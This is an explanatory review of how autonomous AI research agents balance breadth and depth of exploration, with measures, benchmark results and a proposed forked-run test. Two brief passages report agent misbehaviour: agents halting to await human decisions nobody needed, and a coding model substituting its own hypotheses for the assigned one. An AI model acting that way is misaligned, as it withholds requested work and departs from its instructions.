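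METR's own runs on the NanoGPT speedrun are consistent with this. METR estimated the budget at which people would achieve as much as an agent for the same money, and it was between zero and $3,000 for the agents tested. Only newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. In most runs, experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost.

More recent studies compare short and long attempts directly. *GSO* (2025) varied the length of an attempt from 50 to 400 steps and the number of attempts from one to eight on software-optimisation tasks. Adding attempts improved results more efficiently than adding steps, but even with ten attempts the agents solved fewer than one task in five.

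Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave a 27-billion-parameter model long, automatically scored optimisation tasks. On one task, classifying the nodes of a graph, agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The researchers estimated that the longer runs needed to gain about 3.4 points to make up for halving the number of attempts, so several six-hour agents did better than half as many twelve-hour ones.

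They also explain why more attempts soon stop helping. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ independent attempts is approximately

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds slightly less than one standard deviation. Across 12 tasks, 20 agents achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the gain that about 100 agents did.

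Agents did better when they could use each other's results. Wang and colleagues compared 100 separate agents with ten teams of ten, whose members shared a forum, and the teams did better on 10 of the 12 tasks. The difference was greatest where single agents rarely made progress. On a task that involved turning a difficult mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it, so some independence between attempts was useful too.

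Breadth also helped in the *AIRA2* system when later attempts could build on what earlier ones had found. For the same total GPU time, the full system, which builds new solutions from earlier ones, scored higher with eight GPUs in parallel than with one, by 3.1 percentile points at 24 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. But when its eight workers started every solution from scratch, they reached only the 65th percentile after 72 hours. A single GPU that built on its earlier solutions came within two points of that with an eighth of the hardware.

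*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) has the comparison that best separates breadth from depth. On 13 research and engineering tasks, it compares one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long, using the same total budget. With each task's scores normalised to run from 0 to 1, the long runs averaged 0.47 and the best of four short runs averaged 0.54. Having several runs helped because separate runs often got stuck at very different levels. On one task, the best scores from eight long runs ranged from 68.3 to 100.0.

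The advantage of splitting the budget was modest. By my count of the reported means, it helped on nine tasks, hurt on three and made no difference on one. It clearly hurt on a code-breaking problem, where the long runs averaged 155.3 and the best of four short runs averaged 141.1.

Part of the benefit of short attempts may come from the fresh start rather than the extra breadth. On 11 of the tasks, Cai and colleagues periodically cleared a single agent's chat history but let it keep its files. Its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.55, even though it was still pursuing one line of attempts. Over all 13 tasks, a schedule that alternated short parallel attempts with longer work on the best of them scored 0.78, well above either strategy alone.

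### Asking agents for similar ideas

Those comparisons vary the number of attempts and let the agents choose their ideas. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) examines the diversity of the ideas. The researchers collected 11,000 trajectories from six language models on the 75 Kaggle competitions of MLE-bench, using 264,000 GPU-hours. The scaffolds begin by drafting up to five solutions, and the researchers measured diversity by the entropy of the model architectures in those drafts.

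Agents with more diverse drafts won medals more often. The three stronger models, o3 and two versions of gpt-oss, proposed an average of 3.5 different architectures in their first five drafts, and the three weaker ones proposed 2.8. This correlation is weak evidence that diversity helps, because a more capable model may both know more architectures and write better code.

So the researchers ran an experiment with one model, DeepSeek-R1, on 22 of the competitions. Normally, the scaffold prompts the agent to vary its ideas and to start with a simple solution before trying more complex ones. It also shows the agent its earlier drafts each time it writes a new one. In the low-diversity version, the researchers prompted the agent for ideas similar to its earlier drafts and removed the mention of complexity. The share of tasks on which the agent used at most two architectures rose from 40 to 70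 per cent. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points in a greedy scaffold and by 8.4 in one that uses a broader tree search.

About half of that fall came from two competitions, both on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-diversity agents repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also had other solutions. In terms of the formula, the low-diversity agents' ideas were strongly correlated, so one obstacle could make them all fail. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit of diversity to shrink as agents become better at coding, and DeepSeek-R1 is far behind current models.

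The agent wasn't asked for a simple first solution, which could also explain some of the failures, since a simple program is more likely to finish in time. The researchers also tried to vary diversity by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, but the medal rate didn't change. They suspect that temperature also affects how well the agent writes code.

The experiment supports starting with several different ideas, but it gives little evidence about how soon to drop them. Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured only the first drafts, which both scaffolds then repaired and improved. An agent could draft five architectures in the first hour and spend the remaining 23 hours on one of them.

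## How can breadth and depth be measured?

A trajectory may contain hundreds of code versions, logs and notes, so comparing many runs requires numerical measures. Some obvious measures are misleading. For example, measuring depth by the number of experiments per idea would make run C the deepest of the three bird-classifier runs, even though it only tunes a blur. Avoiding this mistake requires knowing what each experiment tested and which earlier result, if any, led to it.

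### Turning a trajectory into data

Measuring breadth and depth starts with splitting the trajectory into experiments. The episodes that Bhushan and colleagues used for Kaggle runs are a good starting point, because they group a crash and its repairs with the version that works. In AIDE, only 45.0 per cent of GPT-5's attempts and 26.2 per cent of Qwen3-32B's succeeded. If every attempt counted as an experiment, a model that is worse at programming would seem to work longer on each idea. But an episode ends only when the code gets a valid score, and some useful experiments never produce one. In run B, for example, the agent examines pictures taken at dusk to learn where its errors come from. To measure depth, it is better to end an experiment at any result the agent can act on.

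Next, a labeller assigns each experiment to an idea. They read the agent's hypothesis and code change, then decide whether the run has already tested the same mechanism. This takes judgement, but people can be fairly consistent on similar questions. In a study by Bhushan and colleagues, three annotators rated how much each episode differed from earlier ones, and their agreement was 0.724 by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

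A strong language model can do much of this rating. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.73 and didn't favour longer plans or longer code. Ratings from the smaller GPT-OSS-120B correlated at only 0.54. The researchers also tried a method that needs less computation, which converts each plan and its code into a list of numbers (an embedding) and measures the distance between lists. Three of their four distance measures correlated with the human ratings at 0.50 to 0.64, and the fourth correlated negatively.

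The last label is the parent, the earlier experiment whose result led to this one. Code histories usually record which version the agent copied and edited instead. In run C, every experiment might start from the best version so far, which would produce a code history up to 24 versions long even though none of the experiments needed an earlier result. A labeller should ask whether the experiment would have made sense before the earlier result came in. If so, it has no parent for the purpose of measuring depth.

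Reasons are harder to label than actions. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the development of 4,465 human Kaggle entries and a smaller set of agent runs. It linked each code version to one main parent and used small language models to label the edits. These labels agreed least with an independent annotator's on the purpose of an edit. *Ideas Have Genomes* (2026) tested whether models can trace how scientific ideas descend from one another. GPT-5.5 answered only 23.1 per cent of the questions exactly right, or 27.3 per cent when it ran in Claude Code. Tracing experiments within one log may be easier, since the agent often states its reasons, but people should still check a sample of the labels.

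It also helps if the agent records its reasons before it sees the result, because an explanation written afterwards can make a lucky guess look like a planned step. In Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week run, the agent had to log its motivation, the relevant literature, the exact change and the budget before submitting an experiment.

Even a reason the agent writes down before an experiment may not be why it chose that experiment. A stricter test would be to restart the run from the point of that choice, change the earlier result and see whether the agent still picks the same experiment. If it does, the choice didn't depend on that result, even if the agent logged the result as its reason.

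### Five measures

Suppose a run has $N$ experiments on $K$ ideas, with $n_k$ experiments on idea $k$, so that idea $k$ receives the share $p_k = n_k/N$. Breadth can then be measured by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy, $H$, is zero if every experiment tests the same idea and $\log_2 K$ if the agent divides its experiments equally among $K$ ideas. Raising 2 to the power $H$ gives the equivalent number of equally used ideas. This number is more informative than a count of the ideas tested. For example, an agent that spends 13 of its 24 experiments on one idea and one on each of 11 others has tested 12 ideas, but its entropy is 2.58 bits, which is equivalent to about six equally used ideas.

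The average number of experiments per idea is $N/K$. The longest chain, $L$, is the number of experiments in the longest sequence where each one depends on the result of the one before. The size of a code change is the share of the code that an experiment rewrites. The tuning share is the number of experiments that only tune, divided by $N$.

The three invented runs have no code, so the size of code changes can't be computed for them, but all the other measures can. In run A, the second experiment on blurring only changes the blur's strength. For the table, we assume that the second experiment on every other idea is similar. In run C, the first experiment tests the idea and the other 23 tune it.

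| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 3.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Equivalent number of ideas | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Experiments per idea | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Longest chain of dependent experiments | At most 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Tuning share | 50% | 0% | 96% |

Entropy ranks the runs correctly by breadth, but experiments per idea misranks them by depth, giving run C 24 and run B 12. Someone using only these two measures would conclude that run C was narrow and deep, when it is narrow and shallow. The longest chain and the tuning share correct this, but both depend on labels for why the agent ran each experiment.

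### Where the measures go wrong

Entropy depends heavily on how finely the labeller divides ideas. If each of run C's 24 combinations of settings counted as an idea, the run's entropy would be $\log_2 24 = 4.58$ bits, higher than run A's. A similar problem can arise in Li's dashcam campaign, where the search space had 108,000 cells but only 120 architectures. An agent could keep one architecture and visit 900 cells by changing only the loss function and training settings. Li tracked the entropy of architectures separately, which comes closer to measuring breadth.

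Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded the general architecture and the specific model family of each draft solution. For o3 running in AIDE, the five most common architectures accounted for 91 per cent of drafts, and the five most common model families for 73 per cent.

Their results also show how the choice of experiments affects the entropy calculation. They reported a correlation of 0.57 between entropy and medals, with entropies from about 2.5 to 4.5 bits. But five drafts can have an entropy of at most $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, so these figures must pool drafts from many tasks. Pooling would give a higher entropy to an agent that always used one architecture for images and another for text, even if it never tried a second idea on any task. The researchers' other measure, the number of different architectures among a run's first five drafts, avoids this problem.

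The same limit makes short runs look narrow. Entropy over $N$ experiments cannot exceed $\log_2 N$, so an agent that crashes after seven can score at most 2.81 bits. Comparisons should use the same number of experiments from each run.

Chain length has a different weakness if it comes from code history, because the rule for accepting proposed edits can change the apparent depth sixfold. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) counted the edits separating programs from the starting program in searches guided by a language model. When the search accepted every proposal, the median in the second half of a run was 48 edits. When it rejected most proposals, the median for the current best program was only 8.

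Code chains can still show whether later generations improve on earlier ones. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), agents developed variants of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training language models. The best score so far rose from 47.8 for the original algorithm to 49.9 after one generation and 52.5 after four, although many of the later variants failed. In each round the system chose three variants to develop further, and the highest-scoring one led to the strongest descendant in 10 of 21 rounds, compared with seven expected by chance. An observer who assumes an agent was right to drop a branch because it scored low will therefore often be wrong.

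The size of a code change doesn't reliably show whether the idea behind it is new. An agent can rewrite a whole file without changing what the experiment tests, and a small change can introduce a new idea. In the first phase of Safdar and Saadeldin's run, only two of 42 hypotheses changed code, while the rest changed the configuration. The first six all concerned the basic architecture, so at least four of those must have been configuration changes. Counting every configuration change as tuning would miss these architectural ideas.

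The tuning share can also reflect the software more than the agent. In Li's campaign, each agent proposed three to five configurations per cycle, and an automatic module expanded the promising ones into variants with different settings, bringing the average to about 25 candidates. At least 80 per cent of the candidates therefore came from the module. To describe what the agents chose, a researcher would have to calculate the tuning share from the agents' proposals alone.

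### Changes of direction

None of the five measures records the order of experiments. An agent that leaves an idea and later returns to it gets the same entropy as one that does all its work on the idea at once, even though returning may correct a premature switch. Yan and colleagues measured such changes of direction on seven Kaggle competitions. They compared 430 human trajectories with those of agents running the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, in two scaffolds. One was Codex, which edits a single working copy, and the other was MLEvolve, which grows a tree of solutions.

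The researchers defined a pivot as an edit that changes the pretrained network, data representation, training objective or validation method. People pivoted in 25 per cent of their edits, Codex in 9 per cent and MLEvolve in 58 per cent. To test whether pivots improved results, they scored each of the three steps after a pivot as +1 if the result got better and −1 if it got worse. The average score was +0.089 for people and −0.008 for MLEvolve, whose gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

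Codex appears to stay with one idea too long, and MLEvolve appears to switch too quickly. Both used the same model, so the difference probably comes from the scaffolds. However, a pivot isn't always a change of idea. A new validation method may just be a better test of the current idea, and swapping one pretrained network for another may be closer to tuning.

Yan and colleagues also counted returns, where a version resembles an older version more than it does the one just before it, with something different in between. The best human competitors returned in 9 per cent of the versions where this was possible, and 78 per cent of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did.

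For MLEvolve, that zero may be partly an artefact, because the researchers treated each path from the tree's root to its tip as a separate trajectory. These trajectories averaged only 5.4 versions. If the search went back to an old node and started a new branch, that would count as another path rather than a return. The result for Codex is easier to interpret, though people had weeks to reconsider and the agents had twelve hours. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent behaved similarly. It sometimes retried a rejected mechanism in a new setting, but it never resumed work from a discarded branch, even during long plateaus.

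### FML-bench's first verdict on breadth

Identifying pivots and labeling ideas require someone to interpret each edit. FML-bench instead computes its measures of exploration directly from the code. Zou and colleagues posted the first version in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The first version tested three agents on eight machine-learning tasks and concluded that broad exploration works better.

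To measure breadth, they used GraphCodeBERT, a model that converts a program into an embedding. The model takes account of how data flow through the program, so renaming a variable has little effect. If $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the embedding of the code at valid step $t$, $n$ is the number of valid steps and $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$ is the average embedding, then the measure is

$$D_{\text{spread}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert \mathbf{e}_t - \bar{\mathbf{e}} \rVert_2$$

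The average distance of the agent's programs from their centre is called exploration diversity in the first version and spread in the second.

The AI Scientist, which the paper describes as broad but shallow, had an average spread of 24.66, compared with 23.50 for AIDE and 8.75 for Claude Code, which the paper describes as narrow yet deep. The AI Scientist running Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best result on four of the eight tasks. Spread also correlated positively with results on five tasks, although the researchers counted any correlation with a $p$-value below 0.15, and each correlation was based on about fifteen runs.

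The comparison with Claude Code is weak because Claude Code completed an average of only 7 of its 100 steps, often stopping when it could have continued. That gave it little chance to be deep, whatever its strategy. It also used a different model, Claude Opus 4.1. AIDE had problems too, since it could edit only one file and its cloud service sometimes failed during a run.

Comparisons that change only the agent or only the model don't support the conclusion well. With GPT-5, The AI Scientist and AIDE had almost identical spread (28.46 and 28.60) and got one best result each. When The AI Scientist switched from GPT-5 to Gemini, its spread fell to 20.86, but it got four best results instead of one. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that spread was not decisive when only the model changed. They also chose the best of each agent's three rounds by its score on the test data, which favors lucky rounds.

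### The controlled version

The second version, from May 2026, fixes most of these problems. It has 18 tasks from ten areas of machine learning, including fairness, privacy and learning from few examples. Zou and colleagues ran six agents three times on each task, for 324 runs of 100 steps each. All six used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same system for running experiments. The benchmark also selected each run's final program by its validation score, without using the test data.

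To compare tasks, the researchers divided the improvement over the starting code by the full range of the task's metric. For a metric where higher is better, let $s$ be the final program's test score, $s_0$ the starting code's score, and $b$ and $w$ the best and worst possible scores. The normalised improvement is then

$$\max\left(0, \frac{s - s_0}{b - w}\right)$$

On one image task, for example, the starting code is 28.7 per cent accurate, so an agent that reaches 53.2 per cent scores 0.245. Three tasks have no natural worst value, so their range runs from the starting score to the best possible score.

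Three new measures of exploration join spread. Reach is the greatest distance from the starting code at any point in the run:

$$D_{\text{reach}} = \max_t \lVert \mathbf{e}_t - \mathbf{e}_{\text{base}} \rVert_2$$

Uniqueness is the number of clusters of similar programs divided by the number of valid steps:

$$U = \frac{\text{number of clusters}}{n}$$

Effective dimension measures whether the agent's programs vary in one main direction or in many. If $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the variances of the embeddings along their main directions, then

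$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(v_1 + v_2 + \dots)^2}{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots}$$

With variances of 5 and 5 in two directions, the effective dimension is $100/50 = 2$. With variances of 9 and 1, it is $100/82 \approx 1.2$, because 90% of the variation lies in one direction.

| Agent | Mean improvement | Spread | Reach | Clusters per 100 valid steps | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 28.4 | 139.6 | 4.7 | 1.45 |
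| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 23.4 | 110.6 | 3.4 | 1.71 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 16.2 | 73.0 | 3.6 | 2.97 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 10.9 | 42.4 | 8.0 | 3.72 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 23.7 | 122.6 | 6.3 | 1.78 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 14.6 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 2.75 |

The original AI Scientist, which won the first version of the benchmark, tied for the lowest average in the second, despite having the second-highest spread and reach. This is good evidence against the earlier conclusion that a broader search is generally better. But the second version also removed each agent's own editor and features such as literature search, so some agents may do better in their original form.

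The two leaders, Autoresearch and The AI Scientist v2, are almost tied, although Autoresearch's greedy search is far simpler. The AI Scientist v2 uses a staged tree search and keeps a journal of earlier experiments. Zou and colleagues suggest that each method suits a different kind of task. Greedy search can collect one gain after another when many small changes help, but it gets stuck when few do, because it throws away any program that isn't immediately better.

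To test this, they calculated each run's opportunity density. Let $P$ be the steps that beat the starting code, $\text{imp}_k$ the improvement at step $k$, and $d_k$ that program's distance from the start. Then

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_{k \in P} \text{imp}_k}{\sum_{k \in P} d_k / D_{\text{reach}}}$$

A high value means the agent gained a lot without moving far relative to its reach. The researchers averaged $\phi$ over all the runs on each task, then called the nine tasks with the highest averages dense and the other nine sparse. On dense tasks, Autoresearch had the highest average improvement, 0.349. On sparse tasks, it averaged 0.035 and came sixth of seven agents, including one that the researchers built later.

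This fits the explanation, but the test is partly circular. The researchers divided the tasks after seeing the results, using the agents' own improvements, so a task on which Autoresearch did very well was more likely to count as dense. A better test would estimate density from separate runs or from random changes to the starting code.

### Which measures predicted success?

Zou and colleagues correlated twelve measures with improvement across the 324 runs. They used Spearman correlations, which compare rankings.

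| Measure | Correlation with improvement | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | +0.115 | 0.039 |
| Effective dimension | −0.140 | 0.011 |
| Spread | +0.094 | 0.091 |
| Uniqueness | +0.012 | 0.823 |
| Average best score so far | +0.784 | < 0.001 |
| First step that beats the starting code | −0.291 | < 0.001 |

They conclude that moving far from the starting code in a consistent direction helps, and that the number of different solutions matters little. The correlations for reach and effective dimension are consistent with this, but they account for only about 1 and 2 per cent of the variation in ranks, respectively. Neither would remain significant under a strict correction for testing twelve measures.

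The correlation for reach may also come largely from differences between tasks. It falls to +0.043 within the dense tasks and +0.026 within the sparse tasks. Agents reached farther on the dense tasks (an average of 102, against 85 on the sparse tasks), and dense tasks by definition offered larger gains. Pooling the two groups would therefore produce a positive correlation even if reaching farther never helped on any single task. The correlation for effective dimension isn't significant within either group (−0.122 and −0.065). When the six agents were analyzed separately, both measures were significant only for AIDE.

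The strong correlation of +0.784 comes partly from how the measure is defined. The measure is the average, over all 100 steps, of the best validation score so far. A run that improves by 0.2 at step 10 and then stops has an average of 0.182 and a final validation improvement of 0.2, while a run that never improves scores zero on both. The two numbers are therefore almost certain to be related, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

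The step at which a run first beats the starting code overlaps less with the outcome. On dense tasks, runs that improved early also tended to finish higher (correlation −0.437). On sparse tasks, where improvements are hard to find, there was almost no relationship (+0.017), so a slow start is a poor reason to give up on a run.

It's also unclear how well the embeddings capture ideas. Zou and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis with a second embedding model, and Bhushan and colleagues found that distance from the average embedding, a measure similar to spread, had a correlation of only 0.589 with human judgements. Reach may also increase just because an agent adds code, since GraphCodeBERT reads long programs in pieces and the researchers add the pieces' embeddings together.

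None of the four exploration measures captures depth in the sense of dependence on earlier results, because all four would stay the same if a run's programs were reordered. A run with high reach and low effective dimension might have followed one idea a long way, or made one large change early and tuned it for the remaining steps.

The researchers also had one person label the type of change in 1,620 steps, five from each run. For every agent, most of these changes were labeled "algorithmic". That category includes both new loss functions and learning-rate schedules, so the labels can't be used to measure how much of the work was tuning.

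### Switching when progress stops

Zou and colleagues built the seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, to combine the two leading approaches. It starts with the same greedy search as Autoresearch. If the best normalised score rises by no more than 0.025 over 50 steps, the agent switches permanently to a broader search, in which it starts up to three branches from its best programs and works on them in turn. Each branch must begin with a different mechanism, not just different settings.

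Within a branch, the agent uses reach and effective dimension to guide its next idea. If progress has stalled close to the starting code (fixation), the agent is instructed to make a deeper change to the algorithm. If progress has stalled while the programs vary in many directions (scattered search), it is instructed to work more on the direction that succeeded most recently.

AdaptiveSearch had a mean improvement of 0.208, compared with 0.193 for The AI Scientist v2 and 0.192 for Autoresearch. It came second on dense tasks, with 0.345, and first on sparse ones, with 0.071. Its overall lead of 0.015 is encouraging but small given how much the runs vary. On one continual-learning task, the best of The AI Scientist v2's three rounds scored 0.727 and the other two averaged 0.16. If the best round had also scored 0.16, that agent's mean over all 18 tasks would have been about 0.01 lower.

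The experiment doesn't show which part of AdaptiveSearch helped. The gain might come from the three branches, the requirement to try different mechanisms, or the later guidance. The agent can't switch before step 51, so the branches share at most 49 steps, or about 16 each. The researchers also designed the agent after studying results on the same 18 tasks. The agent judges whether a branch has stayed too close to the start by comparing the branch's reach with the largest reach in the 324 earlier runs on that task, which an agent working on a new problem wouldn't have.

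## How can a test isolate the model's own preference?

The claim that a model prefers breadth means that it tends to leave ideas early in any scaffold and with any budget, even when continuing would give better results. A broad, shallow trajectory is only weak evidence of this preference, because the apparent changes of idea may come from how someone labelled the run, the scaffold may have forced them, or the agent may have been right to move on.

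### Did the idea change?

Suppose the bird agent first blurs the backgrounds of its training pictures and then crops the pictures tightly around each bird. The agent has stayed with its idea if that idea is to stop the classifier from using the habitat, but it has switched if the idea is to blur backgrounds. Both readings are reasonable, so researchers should write down their rule for what counts as a switch before they read any trajectories, and check whether the result holds under a coarser and a finer rule.

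How well labellers agree depends heavily on what they label. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini labelled research ideas using fixed lists of categories. Two authors checked its labels, and Cohen's kappa was between 0.81 and 0.93, but they could already see the labels, which tends to raise agreement. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), two experts independently named the main heuristic in each of 50 reasoning traces. Their agreement with each other was only 0.37, lower than either expert's agreement with a model (0.45 and 0.48). Agreement on labels for single steps can be lower still. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares GPT-OSS-120B with one person on 56 steps and reports kappas from 0.11 to 0.43.

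Asking whether two ideas match may work better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) splits each idea into parts and has a model judge each part separately. On 40 pairs, the judge agreed closely with the majority of three annotators about the problem and the approach, and less closely about the motivation and the research plan. Random pairs would have been a poor test because the judge finds a complete match in fewer than one in a thousand, so almost all of them would have been an easy "no". Researchers checking labels for agent runs should likewise pick borderline pairs, such as the blur and the crop.

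Code embeddings can differ even when the idea is the same, for instance when an agent splits one script into five files. Cai and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a model describe what each program does and then judge which descriptions were most alike. A map built from some of these judgements reproduced 85 per cent of those held back, compared with 56 per cent for a rule based only on which run each program came from. But the same model wrote and compared the descriptions, so the 85 per cent doesn't show that people would agree with its judgements.

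The description should come from the code that ran, because an agent may log one idea and implement another. Juneja and colleagues found that their coding model replaced the proposed hypothesis with its own alternatives until they told it not to.

An agent may set an idea aside without abandoning it. *Atlas* (2026), a tool for reading long trajectories, distinguishes between paths that the agent pursued, deferred and ruled out. An agent that leaves the blur while it waits for better outlines has deferred it, so that switch should be counted separately.

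### Did the model choose to leave?

Some scaffolds dictate when a model changes direction. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model decides after each round whether to start a new line, extend the best solution, refine it or stop. A few rules in the code can override the model's choice. Every round starts from the original code until something beats the baseline, a fourth extension in a row becomes a new line if the previous three brought no progress, and the last 30 per cent of rounds allow only refining or stopping. In one ten-round forecasting run, the system opened new lines for four rounds, extended the best solution for three, refined it once and stopped. The rules fixed the starting point of the first four rounds and ruled out new ideas in the last three, so the shift from exploring to settling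 down came at least partly from the rules.

A scaffold can also make an agent forget what it was doing. Long runs outgrow the model's context window, so many scaffolds periodically replace the history with a summary (called compaction). *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) copied a coding agent's run at that point and tried different summaries. The agent kept its direction in all 15 runs with the full history, but much less often with the summaries that lost the most information. *ResearchGym* reports a related problem with the Codex scaffold, which may silently open a fresh thread after repeated internal failures. An observer could mistake the lost context for a change of mind.

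The budget can end a run before the agent is able to pursue an idea in depth. If a good idea needs ten linked experiments and the run allows eight, every trajectory will look shallow. GPT-5.6 Sol's run on TabPFN had a milder version of this problem, because the model began to scale up a candidate only after spending most of its budget.

An agent's own explanation of a choice is not enough to show whether the choice came from the model's preference. *Agon* (2026), which describes an autonomous research system, reports that agents sometimes stop and announce that they are waiting for a human decision when none is needed, though this is its developers' observation and not a controlled result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) gives broader evidence that agents' reasoning can be disconnected from their results. It analysed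 agents' reasoning in eight scientific domains and found that in 68 per cent of traces, the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it. An agent that writes "the loss function failed, so I will try cleaner labels" might therefore have tried cleaner labels even if the loss function had worked.

### Was leaving a mistake?

Even when an agent's switch to another idea is free and genuine, it may be the right choice, as when the TabPFN agent dropped signals that hadn't worked for its grader either. In Li and colleagues' puzzles, a program could check which abandoned branches could still lead to a solution, but no such program exists for research.

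The early record of a run is often little help in judging whether that run will succeed. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 recorded attempts at software problems. From the first 20,000 tokens, their models could partly predict which problems agents would solve. But given one successful and one failed attempt at the same problem, the models did about as well as chance at picking the successful one. Comparing runs across tasks can therefore make a hard problem look like a bad decision, so a test of switching has to compare continuations of the same task.

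A coding error can make a good idea fail. In one of Juneja and colleagues' tasks, an agent must learn to navigate mazes, and the best human solution gives it a recurrent memory. Standard search methods also proposed this idea but pruned it after unstable early training. Judging from the trajectories, the methods would seem to have tested memory and found it useless.

Noisy scores can make breadth look better than it is. Suppose an agent tries 24 worthless ideas once each, and the score varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 24 will appear to beat the baseline by about two points on average. If the agent instead ran two worthless ideas twelve times each and averaged the results, the better one would appear to gain less than 0.2 points on average. An agent that must maximise its best visible score therefore has a reason to try many ideas, whatever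 it would otherwise prefer. Scoring on hidden test data at the end of the run removes the false gain from the researchers' results, but it removes the agent's incentive only if the agent knows the hidden score is what counts.

### The forced-continuation test

In all these problems, the value of the path the agent did not take is unknown. A proposed forced-continuation test would estimate it by copying the run when the agent switches ideas. Nobody appears to have run the full test on research agents.

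The researchers would let an agent work normally until it decides to leave an idea with budget remaining. They would then save its files, conversation history, running programs and remaining budget, and restore two copies. One copy must spend its next experiments on the old idea. The other may leave, and receives a neutral message of similar length so that the interruption itself is the same. Both get equal budgets, and hidden data measure how much each improves on the best solution at the fork. If those gains are $G_{\text{stay}}$ and $G_{\text{free}}$, the quantity of interest is

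$$\Delta = G_{\text{stay}} - G_{\text{free}}$$

A positive average $\Delta$ over many forks would support premature switching, while a negative average would mean the agent was generally right to leave. To test for fixation, the researchers would also fork runs when the agent chooses to stay with an idea during a plateau, and force one copy to leave. If the copies forced to leave gain more, the agent was staying too long. If the agent's judgement is sound, forcing it to stay or to leave should not help. An agent with bad timing could show both problems, leaving some ideas too early and staying with others too long.

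If an idea needs ten experiments and the forced copy runs only five, the test would stop too early, just as the agent did. It would be better to measure $\Delta$ at two points, for example after five experiments and after twenty.

The forced copy may also stay on the idea without developing it, by trying new random seeds until it can leave. Labellers would need to check that its later experiments build on earlier ones. If the experiments don't, a $\Delta$ of zero means only that this agent couldn't develop the idea. A stronger agent or a person might have done so from the same files. For example, *PAUSE* (2026) restored 223 failed coding runs to the point just before their first edit. The original agent solved 9 of them when it carried on by itself and 79 when it followed new plans from GPT-5.6 Sol.

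Those 9 successes are also a reason to restore both copies. Some runs that failed once succeed on a second try with no help, so if the researchers compared a forced copy with the original run, they could mistake luck for an effect of the instruction. For the same reason, they should choose the forks before they know how the runs end.

### Tests that come close

Cai and colleagues' experiment is the nearest existing test, though it tells agents to leave an approach instead of making them stay with it. At fixed points in a run, the researchers made four copies of the workspace and told two of them to pick a different approach, even if results got worse at first. If the instruction made no difference, one of those two should win half the rounds. They won 81 of 178, or 46 per cent, which is consistent with chance ($p = 0.26$), so the instruction had no clear effect. But the researchers made the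 copies on a schedule, not when an agent was about to switch, the main method also erased the conversation, and each copy had only about 6 per cent of the run's budget. The result also doesn't show how many copies followed the instruction.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared continuing an attempt with starting over by replaying recorded attempts under 224 combinations of budget and stopping rule. Continuing solved more problems with fewer tokens in 216 of them. This favours persistence, but a fresh attempt at a software problem may use the same idea as the old one, and the agent has to spend tokens relearning everything it had already learned about the code.

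A chain of reasoning is easy to copy exactly. *VERS* (2026) let a model think until its answer had stayed the same four times in a row, then continued from that exact text in several ways. Returning the settled answer immediately gave 39.5 per cent accuracy, 13.7 percentage points lower than letting the model keep thinking. However, this test compares continuing with stopping, whereas an agent that switches ideas keeps working.

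*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) comes closer to real research. An outside program stopped an agent from finishing and made it try combinations it had skipped. In one run, the agent did the extra work and still kept the baseline. Without a second copy of the agent that was free to do something else, such cases can't show whether the extra work was the best use of the budget.

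### How many forks, and at what price?

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of $\Delta$ from fork to fork and $\delta$ the smallest average difference worth detecting. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the test needs about

$$n \approx 7.85\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

forks. If $\delta$ is a quarter of $\sigma$, that is 126. Not every switch will be usable. *SWE-Trail* (2026) had a judge look at decision points in coding runs without knowing the outcomes, and only 31 of 51 offered more than one next action worth comparing. At that rate, 126 usable forks would require about 207 switches.

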